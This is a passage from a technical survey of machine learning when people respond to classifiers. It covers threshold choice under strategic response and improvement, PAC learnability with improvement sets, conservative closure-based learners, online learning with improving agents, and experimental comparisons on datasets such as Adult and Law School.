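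S(w) = β·max(wⱼ/αⱼ).

Suppose an employer gives one point for each month of experience and two for each mark on a course test. A month costs an applicant 0.1, a mark costs 0.4, and the job is worth 1. Experience adds 10 points per unit of cost and test marks add 5, so applicants add experience and can gain up to 10 points before the cost exceeds the value of the job. If the employer wants to accept only people who started at 50 or above, it can raise the cut-off to 60. Applicants who started between 50 and 60 will add enough experience to reach it, and those who started below 50 won't find it worthwhile.

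This shift is right if labels never change. If responses raise the chance of being qualified, Shrivastava and colleagues compare three cut-offs for a single feature: θ*, which is best when nobody responds; θ_s, which minimises the strategic error; and θ_Imp, which minimises the improvement error. They state that if the chance of being qualified rises strictly with the feature, then

θ* ≤ θ_Imp ≤ θ_s.

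Suppose the feature is spread evenly from 0 to 100, people can gain up to 10 points, and the chance of being qualified at feature value x is 1/(1 + e^(−(x−50)/5)), which is one half at x = 50.

| Cut-off | Value | Improvement error rate |
|---|---|---|
| θ* | 50 | 9.1% |
| θ_Imp | 58.4 | 5.2% |
| θ_s | 60 | 5.3% |

The best cut-off is slightly below 60 because people who respond become more likely to be qualified, so the employer can accept some who started below 50.

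The upper half of the ordering does not hold for every rising curve. If the chance of being qualified is (x/100)², which gets steeper as x rises, then θ* is 70.7, θ_s is 80.7 and θ_Imp is 81.1. The difference is larger if the chance stays just above one half from 50 to 65 and then climbs to 1 at 70. θ_s is still 60, but a cut-off of 70 does better because it leads people to move up the steep part of the curve.

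Shrivastava and colleagues prove a weaker result. If responses can't lower the chance of being qualified, θ_s never has a higher improvement error than θ*. They recommend θ_s to designers who can't estimate how labels change. With one feature, the result holds because raising the cut-off from θ* to θ_s affects two groups. People who started just below θ* are now rejected, which is at least as likely to be right as accepting them at θ*. People who started just above θ* are still accepted, but they now have to improve first.

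The result applies to the best possible classifiers, and trained ones can do worse. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments on law school data, which used simulated responses, a trained classifier that anticipated responses but not improvement had an improvement error of 30.1%, compared with 5.3% for an ordinary classifier. It did better than the ordinary classifier on their other four datasets.

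All of this depends on responses not lowering the true label. In the extreme example below, everyone who responds becomes unqualified. One hundred applicants score 49 and another 100 score 55, and each can raise their score by up to 10. Sixty of the higher group start out qualified. The table shows the number of wrong decisions after applicants respond, for two possible numbers of qualified applicants in the lower group.

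| Cut-off | Who responds | Errors if 45 of the lower group start qualified | Errors if 30 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | nobody | 95 | 110 |
| 52 | lower group | 140 | 140 |
| 57 | both groups | 200 | 200 |
| 62 | higher group | 145 | 130 |
| 70 | nobody | 105 | 90 |

If nobody responded, a cut-off of 52 would be best in both cases, so θ* is 52. The strategic error is lowest at 62, so θ_s is 62. The best cut-off for the improvement error is 49, below θ*, when 45 of the lower group start out qualified, and 70, above θ_s, when only 30 do. Even the weaker result fails in the first case, because a cut-off of 62 produces more errors than 52.

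When responding to the classifier lowers the true label, the best cut-offs are the ones that nobody responds to, either because everybody already passes or because nobody can. Moving a cut-off changes who responds and by how much, but only changing the features or their weights can make a harmful response beneficial.

### What each choice requires and how it fails

| Choice | What the designer must know | How it can fail |
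|---|---|---|
| Maximise accuracy after the response | Outcomes after people respond | It rewards a harmful feature that still predicts well, or accepts some deterioration in exchange for correct decisions elsewhere |
| Maximise outcomes | How each reward changes the average outcome | It accepts people who can't improve, or relies on penalties that people can game |
| Use only causal features | Which features are causal, where the label stops being ambiguous, and how much people will spend | It rewards a causal feature whose pursuit does harm, and rejects qualified people who can't afford to respond |
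| Keep all features and predict the new labels | Which features are causal, how people respond, and outcomes from several rounds | Predictions are poor where data are scarce, and exploration sends people there |
| Set weights by the effort they induce | What each action does to each feature, and which actions are good | A cheaper mix of bad actions gives the same features, or people misunderstand the rule |
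| Raise the cut-off by S(w) | The value of acceptance and the cost of raising each feature | If responses lower the label, the best cut-off may be below θ* or above θ_s |

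## When such a classifier can be learned from examples

In the comparisons of cut-offs above, the designer knew the chance of being qualified at each score. Often a designer has only labelled examples from people who had not yet responded to the rule. If nobody responds, a single number called the VC dimension determines which classes of rules a designer can learn from such examples. Attias and colleagues show that it no longer does once responses change the true label, because people can move to feature values that appear nowhere in the examples.

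### When nobody responds

The standard model is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learning algorithm receives random examples from the population, each with its true label f*(x), and outputs a classifier h (from here on, h again denotes the classifier). The designer picks an acceptable error rate ε and an acceptable chance δ of a misleading sample. An algorithm PAC-learns a class H of rules if, for every choice of ε and δ, some finite number of examples is enough for h to have an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

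In the realizable setting, f* is one of the rules in H, but the learner doesn't know which. A proper learner has to publish a rule from H, while an improper learner may publish any rule. For example, a lender that has to use a single cut-off on a credit score needs a proper learner for the class of cut-offs.

A class of rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the points into accepted and rejected, some rule makes that division. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Rules that accept everyone above a cut-off have VC dimension 1, because no cut-off accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. Rules that accept two separate ranges of a score have VC dimension 4. They can divide four scores in any way, but they can't accept the first, third and fifth of five scores while rejecting the second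 and fourth.

A class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If a class can shatter sets of every size, there are always large sets of points on which a learner can't use the labels of some points to predict the labels of the rest. If the dimension is a finite number d, the number of examples a learner needs is roughly proportional to d/ε.

### When people only pretend

In strategic classification, true labels stay fixed, but decisions depend on how people change their features. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version of the VC dimension for this setting. It replaces each rule h with a rule that maps a person's original features to the decision that person receives after responding to h. The strategic VC dimension is the VC dimension of these replacement rules. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*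 (2024) uses the same definition for groups with different costs of changing their features. If the strategic VC dimension is finite, a designer can learn the class in the strategic setting.

Sundaram and colleagues show that, for linear classifiers, the strategic VC dimension is never larger than the ordinary one. With one score, this is because people's responses only shift the effective cut-off. For example, the employer's cut-off of 60 let in everyone who started at 50 or above.

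According to *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024), any PAC-learnable class remains learnable if nobody has more than k possible moves, with about log k times as many examples. Without such a limit, people's responses can make even a very simple class unlearnable. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a class with VC dimension 1 whose strategic VC dimension is infinite, however short the distance people can move.

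Learning is possible here because the strategic loss uses people's labels from before they respond, and the sample contains those labels. A designer who knows how people respond can compute any candidate rule's strategic error on the sample and choose the rule with the lowest error.

### When people really change

The improvement loss uses the label at the point a person moves to, and the sample may contain nobody at that point. Attias and colleagues build their model around this difficulty. Each person has an improvement set Δ(x). The points to which someone might go in response to a rule h form the reaction set, Δ_h(x):

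- If h accepts x, or accepts nothing in Δ(x), the person stays put and Δ_h(x) = {x}.
- Otherwise, Δ_h(x) contains every point of Δ(x) that h accepts.

The loss for that person is

max over x' in Δ_h(x) of 1[h(x') ≠ f*(x')].

Because the loss takes the maximum over a person's options, one misclassified option counts as an error. A rule therefore errs when it accepts someone unqualified, rejects someone qualified who cannot reach an accepted point, or rejects anyone who could move to an accepted point where they would be unqualified. An algorithm PAC-learns a class H with improvements if, for every f* in H, it brings the average loss down to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

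Taking the maximum means assuming that people with several accepted points available always choose an unqualified one if they can. Because this tie-breaking rule is the worst case, the guarantees from Attias and colleagues hold however people really choose. The rule is also realistic when the unqualified point takes less effort, as it did for the athlete.

Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, add that the assumption is compatible with ordinary self-interest. If moving to an unqualified accepted point gives a person a net benefit of 2/3 and moving to a qualified one gives 1/3, everyone who can will move to the unqualified point, even if they don't know f* or want to fool the designer.

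Shrivastava and colleagues avoid both the worst case and the missing labels. They fix a tie-breaking rule in advance, so each person has one known destination, and they give the learner access to an oracle that returns the true chance of being qualified at any point. If that chance is η(x) at the old point and η(x') at the new one, an unqualified person who moves becomes qualified with probability

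(η(x') − η(x)) / (1 − η(x)).

For example, half of the unqualified people who move from a 40% to a 70% chance of being qualified become qualified. With the oracle, the learner can compute the improvement error of every candidate rule on the sample, and Shrivastava and colleagues prove that it can then get close to the best rule in the class even if none is perfect. But a designer who has only past examples lacks the information the oracle supplies. The formula also makes sense only if moving never lowers the chance of being qualified.

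### Why the VC dimension no longer settles the question

Attias and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning with improvements.

A class can be learnable even if its VC dimension is infinite. Suppose that everyone can reach every point. The learner draws (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples, which is 60 if ε and δ are both 5%. If one of them is qualified, the learner publishes a rule that accepts only that person's exact features. Everyone else then moves there and becomes qualified, so the rule makes no errors. If none of the examples is qualified, the learner rejects everybody, which is wrong only for the people who are qualified. When they make up more than 5% of the population, the chance of drawing no qualified examples is at most 5%.

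The learner needs only one set of feature values that everyone can reach and at which they would be qualified. The complexity of f* doesn't matter because the learner never determines who was qualified to begin with. Ordinary PAC learning cannot guarantee zero error from a finite sample in a case like this.

The counterexample in the other direction uses rules that accept two ranges of a single feature, a class with VC dimension 4. The feature is spread evenly over the population from 0 to 1. People between 1/4 and 3/4 are qualified, except at one value b in that range, and everyone outside the range is unqualified. The two accepted ranges are therefore 1/4 to b and b to 3/4, excluding b itself. People between 1/4 and 3/4 can't change their feature, and people outside that range can change it to any value.

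No finite sample will contain b, since the chance that a random person has exactly that value is zero. In ordinary learning this is harmless, because a rule that accepts the whole middle is wrong only at b, where there are no people. With improvements, the half of the population outside the middle can move to b if the rule accepts it, and under worst-case tie-breaking they do. Accepting less of the middle lowers that risk but rejects qualified people who can't move. The table assumes that b is equally likely to be anywhere in the middle.

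| Part of the middle accepted | Qualified people rejected | Chance that the rule accepts b | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Half | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Attias and colleagues prove that the expected error is at least 25%, which is enough to rule out learning. A direct calculation gives 50% for every rule that accepts only points in the middle. Accepting anyone outside the middle is no better, because those people are unqualified and everyone else outside can join them. Improper learning doesn't help, because the calculation covers any rule the learner could publish, and more data doesn't help either. Yet f* itself would make no errors, because everyone who moves to be accepted by it becomes qualified.

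Real features rarely have a single bad value, but a rare bad combination of values has much the same effect. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is unqualified but has a profile that looks acceptable. A sample of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including such a person. If nobody changes their features in response to the classifier, wrongly accepting this profile adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. If people do change their features, the increase depends on how many of them can adopt the profile.

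### How much depends on the worst case

An obvious objection to the two-range example is that it has half the population choose b, the only bad value among those accepted. People don't know f*, so they have no reason to choose b. If they chose at random from the accepted range, the chance of landing on b would be zero. If each took the shortest move, people below 1/4 would stop at the bottom of the accepted range and people above 3/4 at the top. A learner could then accept everything between the lowest and highest qualified values in its sample. Both ends would be safe, and with enough examples the error would be close to zero.

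So the impossibility in this example comes entirely from the tie-breaking. Attias and colleagues say in their presentation of the paper that classes with small VC dimension can become hard to learn, "especially with adversarial tie-breaking".

A learner that succeeds under the worst-case assumption also succeeds however else people choose, but one that fails may still do well with real people. A designer who has evidence about how people choose should therefore use it. That evidence may also show that the worst case accurately describes people's choices, as it does for the athlete, because the unqualified destinations are consistently easier to reach. A designer should be most willing to plan for the worst case when there is an easy but harmful way to change the feature.

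### Comparison with strategic classification

Learning with improvements can be much easier than strategic classification. Suppose again that everyone can reach every point, and that half the population is qualified. In the strategic setting, a rule that accepts nobody is wrong about the qualified half, and a rule that accepts even one point is wrong about the unqualified half, who all pretend to be there, so every rule has an error of at least 50%. With improvements, a rule that accepts only a single qualified point has zero error, because everyone who moves there becomes qualified.

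Sharma and Sun use the same argument to show that strategic learning can't succeed for every Δ, except in classes where almost everybody has the same label. Many useful classes, however, can be learned with improvements for every Δ.

Improvements never make learning harder if every accepted point that a person can reach is truly qualified. Nobody can then go from qualified to unqualified, and the comparison of the two losses showed that only this change can make the improvement loss larger than the strategic loss. Every rule's improvement error is therefore no higher than its strategic error, so a learner that does well in the strategic setting does at least as well with improvements.

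Learning with improvements can be harder than strategic classification only where deterioration is possible, meaning that some qualified people can move to points where they would be unqualified.

Attias and colleagues state that learning with improvements can be harder, because a finite strategic VC dimension doesn't guarantee learnability in that setting. Their theorem is true, but the published proof is invalid, and Naggita's thesis repeats the proof unchanged.

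The proof again uses rules that accept two ranges of a feature spread evenly from 0 to 1. People are qualified from 1/2 upwards, except at one value b between 3/4 and 1. Those below 3/4 can move by less than 1/4 in either direction, and the rest can't move. According to the proof, no learner can get the expected error below 1/16, because a rule that accepts b will draw in qualified people from between 5/8 and 3/4. But a rule that accepts everything from 1/2 upwards already accepts those people, so they have no reason to move. Only people below 1/2 move, and they can't reach 3/4, so they all land on qualified points and the rule's error is zero.

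The earlier two-range example proves the theorem instead. Its strategic VC dimension is 4. If a rule accepts anything, everyone outside the middle ends up accepted, so a rule that leaves one of them rejected must reject everybody. A shattered set therefore can't contain an outside point and any other point. People in the middle can't move, so for them the strategic VC dimension equals the ordinary one.

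With this repair, the theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a finite strategic VC dimension only guarantees that the learner can approach the lowest strategic error in the class. In the two-range example that error is 50%, because any rule that accepts anyone accepts the whole unqualified half. The strategic problem is therefore learnable in the formal sense, but the result is useless. Qualified people in that example can't move, so no rule's improvement error exceeds its strategic error.

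A small change to the example creates a real gap. The change adds two profiles, A and B, that nobody has yet. Exactly one of them is qualified, and each is equally likely to be that one. People in the middle can now move only to A or B, while people outside the middle can still reach any value from 0 to 1 but not A or B.

In the strategic setting, the designer can accept only A. All the qualified people move there and the unqualified can't, so the strategic error is zero. In the setting with improvements, moving to A has a 50% chance of making the qualified half of the population unqualified, so the same rule has an expected error of 25%. No other rule has a lower expected error. Also accepting a part of the middle that contains a share p of the population raises the expected error to 25% plus p/2, because the rule may now accept b.

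### Classes that are safe whatever people can do

The failures above all involve a rule that accepts a point without evidence that it is qualified. Intersection-closed classes of rules let a learner avoid this. A class is intersection-closed if, for any finite set of points, one of its rules accepts exactly the region shared by all its rules that accept those points. Cut-offs on one score have this property, since the points accepted by both a cut-off of 50 and a cut-off of 60 are the points accepted by 60. So do rules that set a separate minimum for each feature or accept a box-shaped region.

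Two-range rules don't have it. The ranges 0–2 and 3–10 overlap with the ranges 0–6 and 7–10 in three pieces: 0–2, 3–6 and 7–10.

Attias and colleagues prove that every intersection-closed class with finite VC dimension is learnable with improvements, for any improvement sets and any population. The learner publishes the smallest rule in the class that accepts all the qualified people in the sample. The proof is short:

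1. The true rule f* also accepts all those people, so the smallest such rule accepts nobody whom f* rejects. It has no false positives.
2. Anyone the rule accepts is therefore qualified, and the decision is correct.
3. Anyone who moves to an accepted point becomes or stays qualified, so that decision is correct too.
4. The remaining people are rejected and can't move. The rule is wrong about them only if they are qualified, and it would have been just as wrong if nobody could respond.
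5. Known results for ordinary PAC learning keep the share of such people below ε, with about as many examples as usual.

Suppose the athlete's selectors measure endurance as well as sprint power and look for a minimum on each. If the qualified athletes in their sample score (61, 47), (66, 44) and (70, 50) for endurance and power, the strictest rule that accepts all three requires at least 61 for endurance and 44 for power. If the true requirement is also a pair of minimums, such as at least 60 for endurance and no minimum for power, nobody can become unqualified by training to meet this rule.

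Attias and colleagues also prove a partial converse, for proper learners and a finite set of possible points. If every rule in the class rejects some particular point, and the class is not intersection-closed on the other points, then there are a population and improvement sets for which every proper learner fails. The error comes from people at the always-rejected point, who can move to a point that doesn't appear in the sample. The learner has to choose between rules that fit the sample but classify that point differently.

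The condition about an always-rejected point can't simply be dropped. Suppose there are only two points and two rules, one accepting only the first point and the other only the second. The rules accept no point in common, and the class has no rule that rejects both points, so it is not intersection-closed. But it is easy to learn, because a single example shows which rule is true.

### The exact condition for proper learning

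Sharma and Sun close the gap between the two results. A rule in H is the least rule for a sample if it fits the sample and accepts only people whom every other fitting rule in H also accepts. H is nearly minimally consistent if there is a least rule for every finite sample that contains at least one unqualified person and that some rule in H fits. Sharma and Sun prove that a proper learner can learn H with improvements, for all improvement sets and all populations, if and only if H has finite VC dimension and is nearly minimally consistent.

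The finite VC dimension is necessary because the theorem covers the case where nobody can move, which is ordinary PAC learning. For the other condition, suppose some sample with an unqualified person has no least rule. Suppose also that the population consists of the people in that sample, in equal numbers, and that only the unqualified person can move, to any point. Any rule that misclassifies someone in the sample has an error rate that no amount of data removes. Because there is no least rule, any rule that fits the sample accepts some point that another fitting rule rejects. That other rule could be the true one, in which case the unqualified person moves to that point and is wrongly accepted.

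In the other direction, the learner publishes the least rule that fits its sample whenever the sample includes an unqualified person. The true rule also fits the sample, so the least rule has no false positives, and the argument for intersection-closed classes applies. If the sample contains only qualified people, the learner publishes any rule that fits. A large sample with no unqualified people means nearly everybody is qualified. The published rule then accepts nearly everybody, and people it accepts don't move, so hardly anyone can be drawn to a false positive.

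This last step is why the condition includes the word "nearly". If a learner must never publish a rule with false positives, there must be a least rule even for samples that contain only qualified people. This stricter condition is known from earlier work on one-sided error. Sharma and Sun show that the two conditions differ, using a class of three rules on three points in which each rule rejects exactly one point. Seeing the unqualified point identifies the correct rule, but seeing one qualified point leaves two possible rules, and neither is least because each accepts a point the other rejects.

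A more familiar example is a measurement whose designer doesn't know whether high or low values are good. The class contains every rule that accepts people at or above some cut-off, every rule that accepts people at or below one, and the rule that rejects everyone. If the only example is a qualified person at 60, both "60 or more" and "60 or less" fit, and neither contains the other, so there is no least rule. An unqualified person at 40 would rule out every "at or below" rule that accepts 60, making "60 or more" the least rule that fits.

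Linear classifiers with two or more features and unknown weights fail the test. Many lines separate one qualified person from one unqualified person, and the region where all these rules agree is not one side of any line. Under some improvement sets, therefore, no proper learner that must publish a weighted sum can succeed. A designer can restore the guarantee by fixing the weights beforehand and learning only the cut-off, or by using a separate minimum for each feature, but only if the true rule has that form. The theorem also requires success under all improvement sets, so a class that fails the test may still be learnable for the moves people can really make.

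### What an improper learner can add

An improper learner, which may publish rules outside H, can sometimes succeed where a proper one can't. Sharma and Sun describe a version of the two-range problem in which everyone can move by up to 1/2, and H contains only the rules that accept every value from 1/4 to 3/4 except one. Any rule in H other than the true one accepts the bad value b, which at least a quarter of the population can reach. An improper learner can publish a rule that accepts only two qualified values from its sample, one below 1/2 and one above. Everyone can reach one of them, so the error is zero.

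Sometimes H lacks only the rule that rejects everyone. Suppose H contains a rule that accepts only point 1 and a rule that accepts only point 2, and everyone starts at point 3 and can reach both. A proper learner must accept point 1 or point 2 without evidence of which is qualified, and if it guesses wrong, everyone moves to an unqualified point. An improper learner rejects everyone until it has seen an example at point 1 or 2, either of which reveals the true rule. This strategy works for any population and any improvement sets. H is therefore a counterexample to Sharma and Sun's claim that a class an improper learner can handle for all improvement sets is also properly learnable. Adding "reject everyone" to H makes it nearly minimally consistent.

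Attias and colleagues leave open which combinations of class and improvement sets an improper learner can handle in general. *Online Learning with Improving Agents* (2026) studies a related problem in which people arrive one at a time, and extends earlier results to infinite classes and general improvement sets.

### When the true rule is not in the class

The guarantees above for learning with improvements all assume that f* belongs to H, except for Shrivastava and colleagues' result, which relies on an oracle. Attias and colleagues give an example of how badly learning can go without this assumption. The feature is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and people are unqualified if their value is negative or rational (a fraction of two whole numbers). Everyone can move to any rational number, and the learner may accept any collection of up to k open intervals.

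If nobody responds, accepting everyone between 0 and 1 gives zero error, because the unqualified people in that range have rational values, and the chance that a random person has a rational value is zero. But every interval contains rational numbers, so if the rule accepts any interval, everyone below zero can move to an unqualified point inside it, and the error is at least 50%. Accepting nobody also gives 50% error. A class can therefore contain a rule with zero error when nobody responds, but no rule with less than 50% error when people do.

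Classifiers built on proxy features often can't express the true rule. For example, selectors who measure only sprint power can't set a requirement for endurance. They might still find a cut-off that made no errors on past athletes, but they couldn't use that record or any of the learnability theorems to predict what happens to the endurance of athletes who train to reach it.

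## Learning a conservative classifier, and what caution costs

A conservative classifier accepts people only where the evidence for a positive true label is strong, even though it rejects some qualified people at first. The closure algorithm, which the earlier guarantee for intersection-closed classes relied on, is the standard way to learn a conservative classifier for those classes, such as cut-offs and boxes. It finds every rule in the class that accepts all the qualified examples, then publishes the rule that accepts only the points all those rules accept. As shown earlier, this rule has no false positives if the true rule is in the class.

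### A single cut-off

Attias and colleagues start with a score spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an unknown true cut-off. The algorithm publishes the lowest qualified score in the sample, or 1 if there is none, so the published cut-off is never below the true one. If people can raise their scores by up to r = 0.05 and the published cut-off is at most 0.05 above the true one, every qualified person it rejects can reach it, and the improvement error is zero.

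The error is zero if at least one example lands within 0.05 above the true cut-off. The chance that m examples all miss this range is 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. So 59 examples give zero error with 95% probability. This assumes a true cut-off of at most 0.95. Above that, any sample works, because every qualified person can reach a score of 1. If nobody could change their score, the same 59 examples would leave an average error of about 1.7%.

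More generally, if scores are spread evenly, a sample large enough to keep the ordinary error below ε keeps the improvement error below ε − r, or at zero if r is larger than ε. If scores are not spread evenly, the reduction is the share of people whose scores are within r below the published cut-off.

A cut-off 0.01 too high causes no errors here, but one 0.01 too low causes a 6% error. It wrongly accepts the 1% of people just below the true cut-off and another 5% who move up to the lower cut-off and stop there, still unqualified. Sharma and Sun similarly conclude that raising the cut-off for a college entrance exam a little is often harmless, but setting it even slightly below the true one can be very harmful.

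### Several features

A box-shaped rule sets a minimum and a maximum for each feature, and the closure algorithm publishes the smallest box that contains all the qualified examples. Suppose two features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the true box measures 0.44 by 0.34, and people can change each feature by up to 0.05. The error is zero if every side of the published box is within 0.05 of the true side, and 231 examples are enough for this with 95% probability. With d features, the number needed grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, as in ordinary learning.

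If the published box measures 0.40 by 0.30 and sits in the middle of the true one, 8% of the population can move into it. About 3% of the population were already qualified, and the other 5% become qualified by moving. Attias and colleagues' theorem for boxes subtracts all of these people from the error bound. It should subtract only those who were already qualified, because rejecting the others was not an error.

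Linear rules with unknown weights have no smallest rule for the algorithm to publish. Attias and colleagues study a version in which people are spread evenly over a sphere, the true rule accepts one side of a plane through the centre, and people can move through an angle r in any direction. Their learner accepts a point only if every linear rule consistent with the sample accepts it. Once all those rules are within an angle r of the true one, any qualified person can reach the accepted region by moving directly away from the true boundary. Getting the rules that close takes (d + log(1/δ))/r examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

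The region this learner accepts can have a complicated shape. A simpler option is to learn one linear rule to within an angle of r/2 and then raise its cut-off by r/2. This also gives zero error, and the published rule is still a weighted sum with a cut-off.

Some profiles, such as lists of qualifications, have no natural distance between them. For these, Attias and colleagues use a graph whose links show which profiles people can move between. Any set of profiles may be the qualified ones, and the learner accepts the qualified profiles in its sample and no others. The error is zero if every qualified profile is either in the sample or linked to a qualified profile in the sample.

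Suppose there are n equally common profiles and each qualified one has links to at least s other qualified ones. The number of examples needed is then on the order of

n(log n + log(1/δ)) / (s + 1).

194 examples are enough for zero error with 95% probability when there are 1,000 profiles and s = 49. Without any links, the same calculation gives about 9,900 examples. For some graphs, no method can do much better than this bound. But s depends on the unknown labels, so the learner can't tell when it has enough examples, and Attias and colleagues leave that problem open. An expert who already knows the labels could choose the examples instead. If the qualified profiles form groups of 50 within which everyone can move freely, one example per group is enough.

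Sharma and Sun show that accepting only the qualified examples also works for numerical features, however complicated the true rule is, if everyone can move a distance r in any direction. Almost every qualified person must be within distance r of a qualified example in the sample. Suppose N balls of radius r/2 cover nearly all the qualified people and each ball holds at least a share β of them. The learner then needs about (1/β)·log(N/δ) examples. That number becomes impractical with many features. With ten evenly spread features, halving r divides β by about 1,000.

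### When some labels are wrong

The closure algorithm treats every "qualified" label as correct, but some may be wrong. Sharma and Sun describe a weak student who passes because the questions happened to cover the small part of the syllabus they had reviewed. One such example can lower the published cut-off below the true one. If the true cut-off is 0.6 and 5% of labels are wrong, a sample of 59 has an 83% chance of including an unqualified person marked as qualified.

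Their remedy, for linear rules, starts with a standard learner that tolerates wrong labels and finds a rule close to the best one. The designer then accepts only the points that every rule within a small angle of it accepts. The only remaining errors come from the randomness of the labels themselves, whereas ordinary learning only approaches that level. (The paper sets the angle at r. The argument needs r/2, but this changes the sample size only by a constant factor.)

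If every label is wrong with the same probability ν, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d/(r(1 − 2ν)). If the probability varies between people and ν is only its upper limit, the bound is roughly d/(r²(1 − 2ν)²). Raising ν from 10% to 40% multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16. These results assume that people's features follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve.

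### When people arrive one at a time

Sharma and Sun also consider people who arrive one by one, in the worst possible order, and whose possible moves are given by a known graph. After each decision, the learner receives feedback on whether it made a mistake, but not on where the person moved.

The usual method for such problems is a majority vote. The learner keeps a list of the rules that could still be true and accepts a person when most of those rules do. After a mistake, it deletes the rules that were wrong about that person. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes on a class of |H| rules.

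When people can move, this method can repeat the same mistake forever. Suppose people with one unqualified profile can move to any of ten others, nine of them qualified. The list contains ten rules, which all reject the starting profile, and each also rejects a different one of the ten others. Each of those ten profiles is therefore accepted by nine rules, so the majority vote accepts them all, and in the worst case the person moves to the unqualified one. The learner deletes none of the rules because they all correctly reject the starting profile, so the next person from that profile causes the same mistake.

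Sharma and Sun make the vote cautious. If D is the largest number of moves available to any one person, the learner accepts a point only if at least D/(D + 1) of the remaining rules accept it. When someone moves and the result is a mistake, the learner deletes every rule that accepts all the points that person could have chosen. The true rule remains because it rejects at least one of those points. In the example, nine votes out of ten is less than 10/11, so the learner accepts none of the ten profiles and correctly rejects people who stay at the starting profile.

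Each mistake now removes at least 1/(D + 1) of the list, so the learner makes at most (D + 1)·ln|H| mistakes. If no rule in the class is perfect, the learner halves a rule's weight instead of deleting it. The bound is then proportional to D·(m + log|H|), where m is the number of mistakes the best rule makes.

*Online Learning with Improving Agents* shows that the factor D disappears when the learner sees each person before publishing a rule. The learner can classify that person's current profile and reject all others, so nobody moves and the ordinary mistake bound applies. Sharma and Sun also prove that some problems force at least D − 1 mistakes when an adversary chooses the person after seeing the rule. A designer who publishes one rule for everybody faces this harder setting.

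The same paper finds the exact minimum number of mistakes for learners that don't randomize. This minimum can be zero even when the number of mistakes would be unlimited in ordinary learning. For example, if everybody can take a course that is known to make them qualified, the learner can avoid mistakes by accepting only people who have taken it.

The paper extends the exact result in three ways:

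- **Many classes:** there can be several ranked outcomes, such as a poster, a spotlight talk or a full talk at a conference.
- **Limited budgets:** moves can have costs, so people move only if the better outcome is worth more to them than the move.
- **Bandit feedback:** the learner finds out only that a decision was wrong, not which outcome was right. With k possible outcomes, this multiplies the number of mistakes by at most a factor on the order of D·k·log k.

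### Estimating the outcome instead

Caution is one way to deal with having no labels at the points people move to. Shrivastava and colleagues instead estimate those labels from past data and simulate the responses. Their plug-in algorithm works as follows:

1. Use part of the data to fit η̂(x), an estimate of the chance that someone with features x is qualified.
2. For the current weights and cut-off, calculate each person's best response under the linear costs described earlier.
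3. Put η̂ into the earlier formula for the chance that an unqualified person who moves becomes qualified.
4. Penalize accepting people who would probably be unqualified after moving and rejecting those who would probably be qualified.
5. Adjust the weights and cut-off to reduce the total penalty, and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the version that did best on separate validation data.

They prove that the improvement error is at most the average training penalty, plus terms that shrink as the sample grows, plus 4Cε_η. C is a limit on the size of the scores, and ε_η is the largest error in η̂ at any point people can reach. More data for steps 2 to 5 doesn't reduce this last term. If C is 2 and the largest error is 0.05, the term is 0.4, so the bound guarantees very little.

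The table gives the improvement error in their experiments. The cautious classifier is their implementation of the approach of Attias and colleagues.

| Data | Ordinary | Anticipates gaming only | Plug-in | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 62.4% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 17.9% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 38.9% | 32.5% | 22.0% | 25.7% |
| Law School | 5.3% | 30.1% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| ACS Income | 40.6% | 19.5% | 6.4% | 36.1% |
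| Synthetic | 36.6% | 21.1% | 6.3% | 8.1% |

A cautious classifier can miss a lot of improvement. The plug-in algorithm did best on every dataset except Adult, and the largest gap between it and the cautious classifier was on ACS Income. There, 135 people moved in response to the cautious classifier and 85 of them became qualified, while 2,640 moved in response to the plug-in and 2,310 of them became qualified.

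The setup of the comparison favours the plug-in, though. Shrivastava and colleagues modelled the chance of being qualified with a logistic regression, the kind of relation their method assumes. They acknowledge that the cautious method was designed for a different model of how people move. Their simulation also rules out deterioration.

### Tests of cautious training

In their experiments, Attias and colleagues did allow people to lose a positive label. They used three real datasets and a synthetic one. For each, they fitted a decision tree to all the data until it made almost no errors, and treated the tree as the true rule f*. They then trained a neural network on 70% of the data to act as the published classifier, and tested it on the rest.

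To make the network cautious, they trained it to minimize

−(1/n) Σ [w_FP(1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) + w_FN·y·log ŷ],

where y is the true label and ŷ is the network's estimated probability that the person is qualified. Raising w_FP relative to w_FN makes false positives more costly. They tried values of w_FP from 1 to 8, and in one comparison on Adult the ratio was 4,400. (The figure captions seem to swap the two weights.) They also tried a simpler form of caution, accepting people only if ŷ was above 0.9 instead of 0.5.

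Each rejected person in the test data could change certain features by up to a budget r. A program searched within that budget for a change that would get the person accepted by the network, and the tree then determined the person's new label.

| Data | Positive label | People in the test | Error of the standard network before anyone moves | Accuracy of the "true" tree on people left out of its training |
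|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 9,049 | 15.9% | 80.5% |
| OULAD | passing an online course | 6,469 | 32.2% | 59.5% |
| Law School | passing the bar exam | 6,240 | 9.9% | 84.3% |
| Synthetic | invented | 669 | 0.6% | 99.5% |

The cautious networks started with more errors than the standard ones, mostly because they rejected qualified people. Once people could move, the cautious networks' error fell quickly, nearly to zero on Adult and to zero on the synthetic data. Most of this drop came with budgets of up to 2. The standard networks improved much less, because the people who became qualified by moving were largely offset by others who moved to points where they were unqualified.

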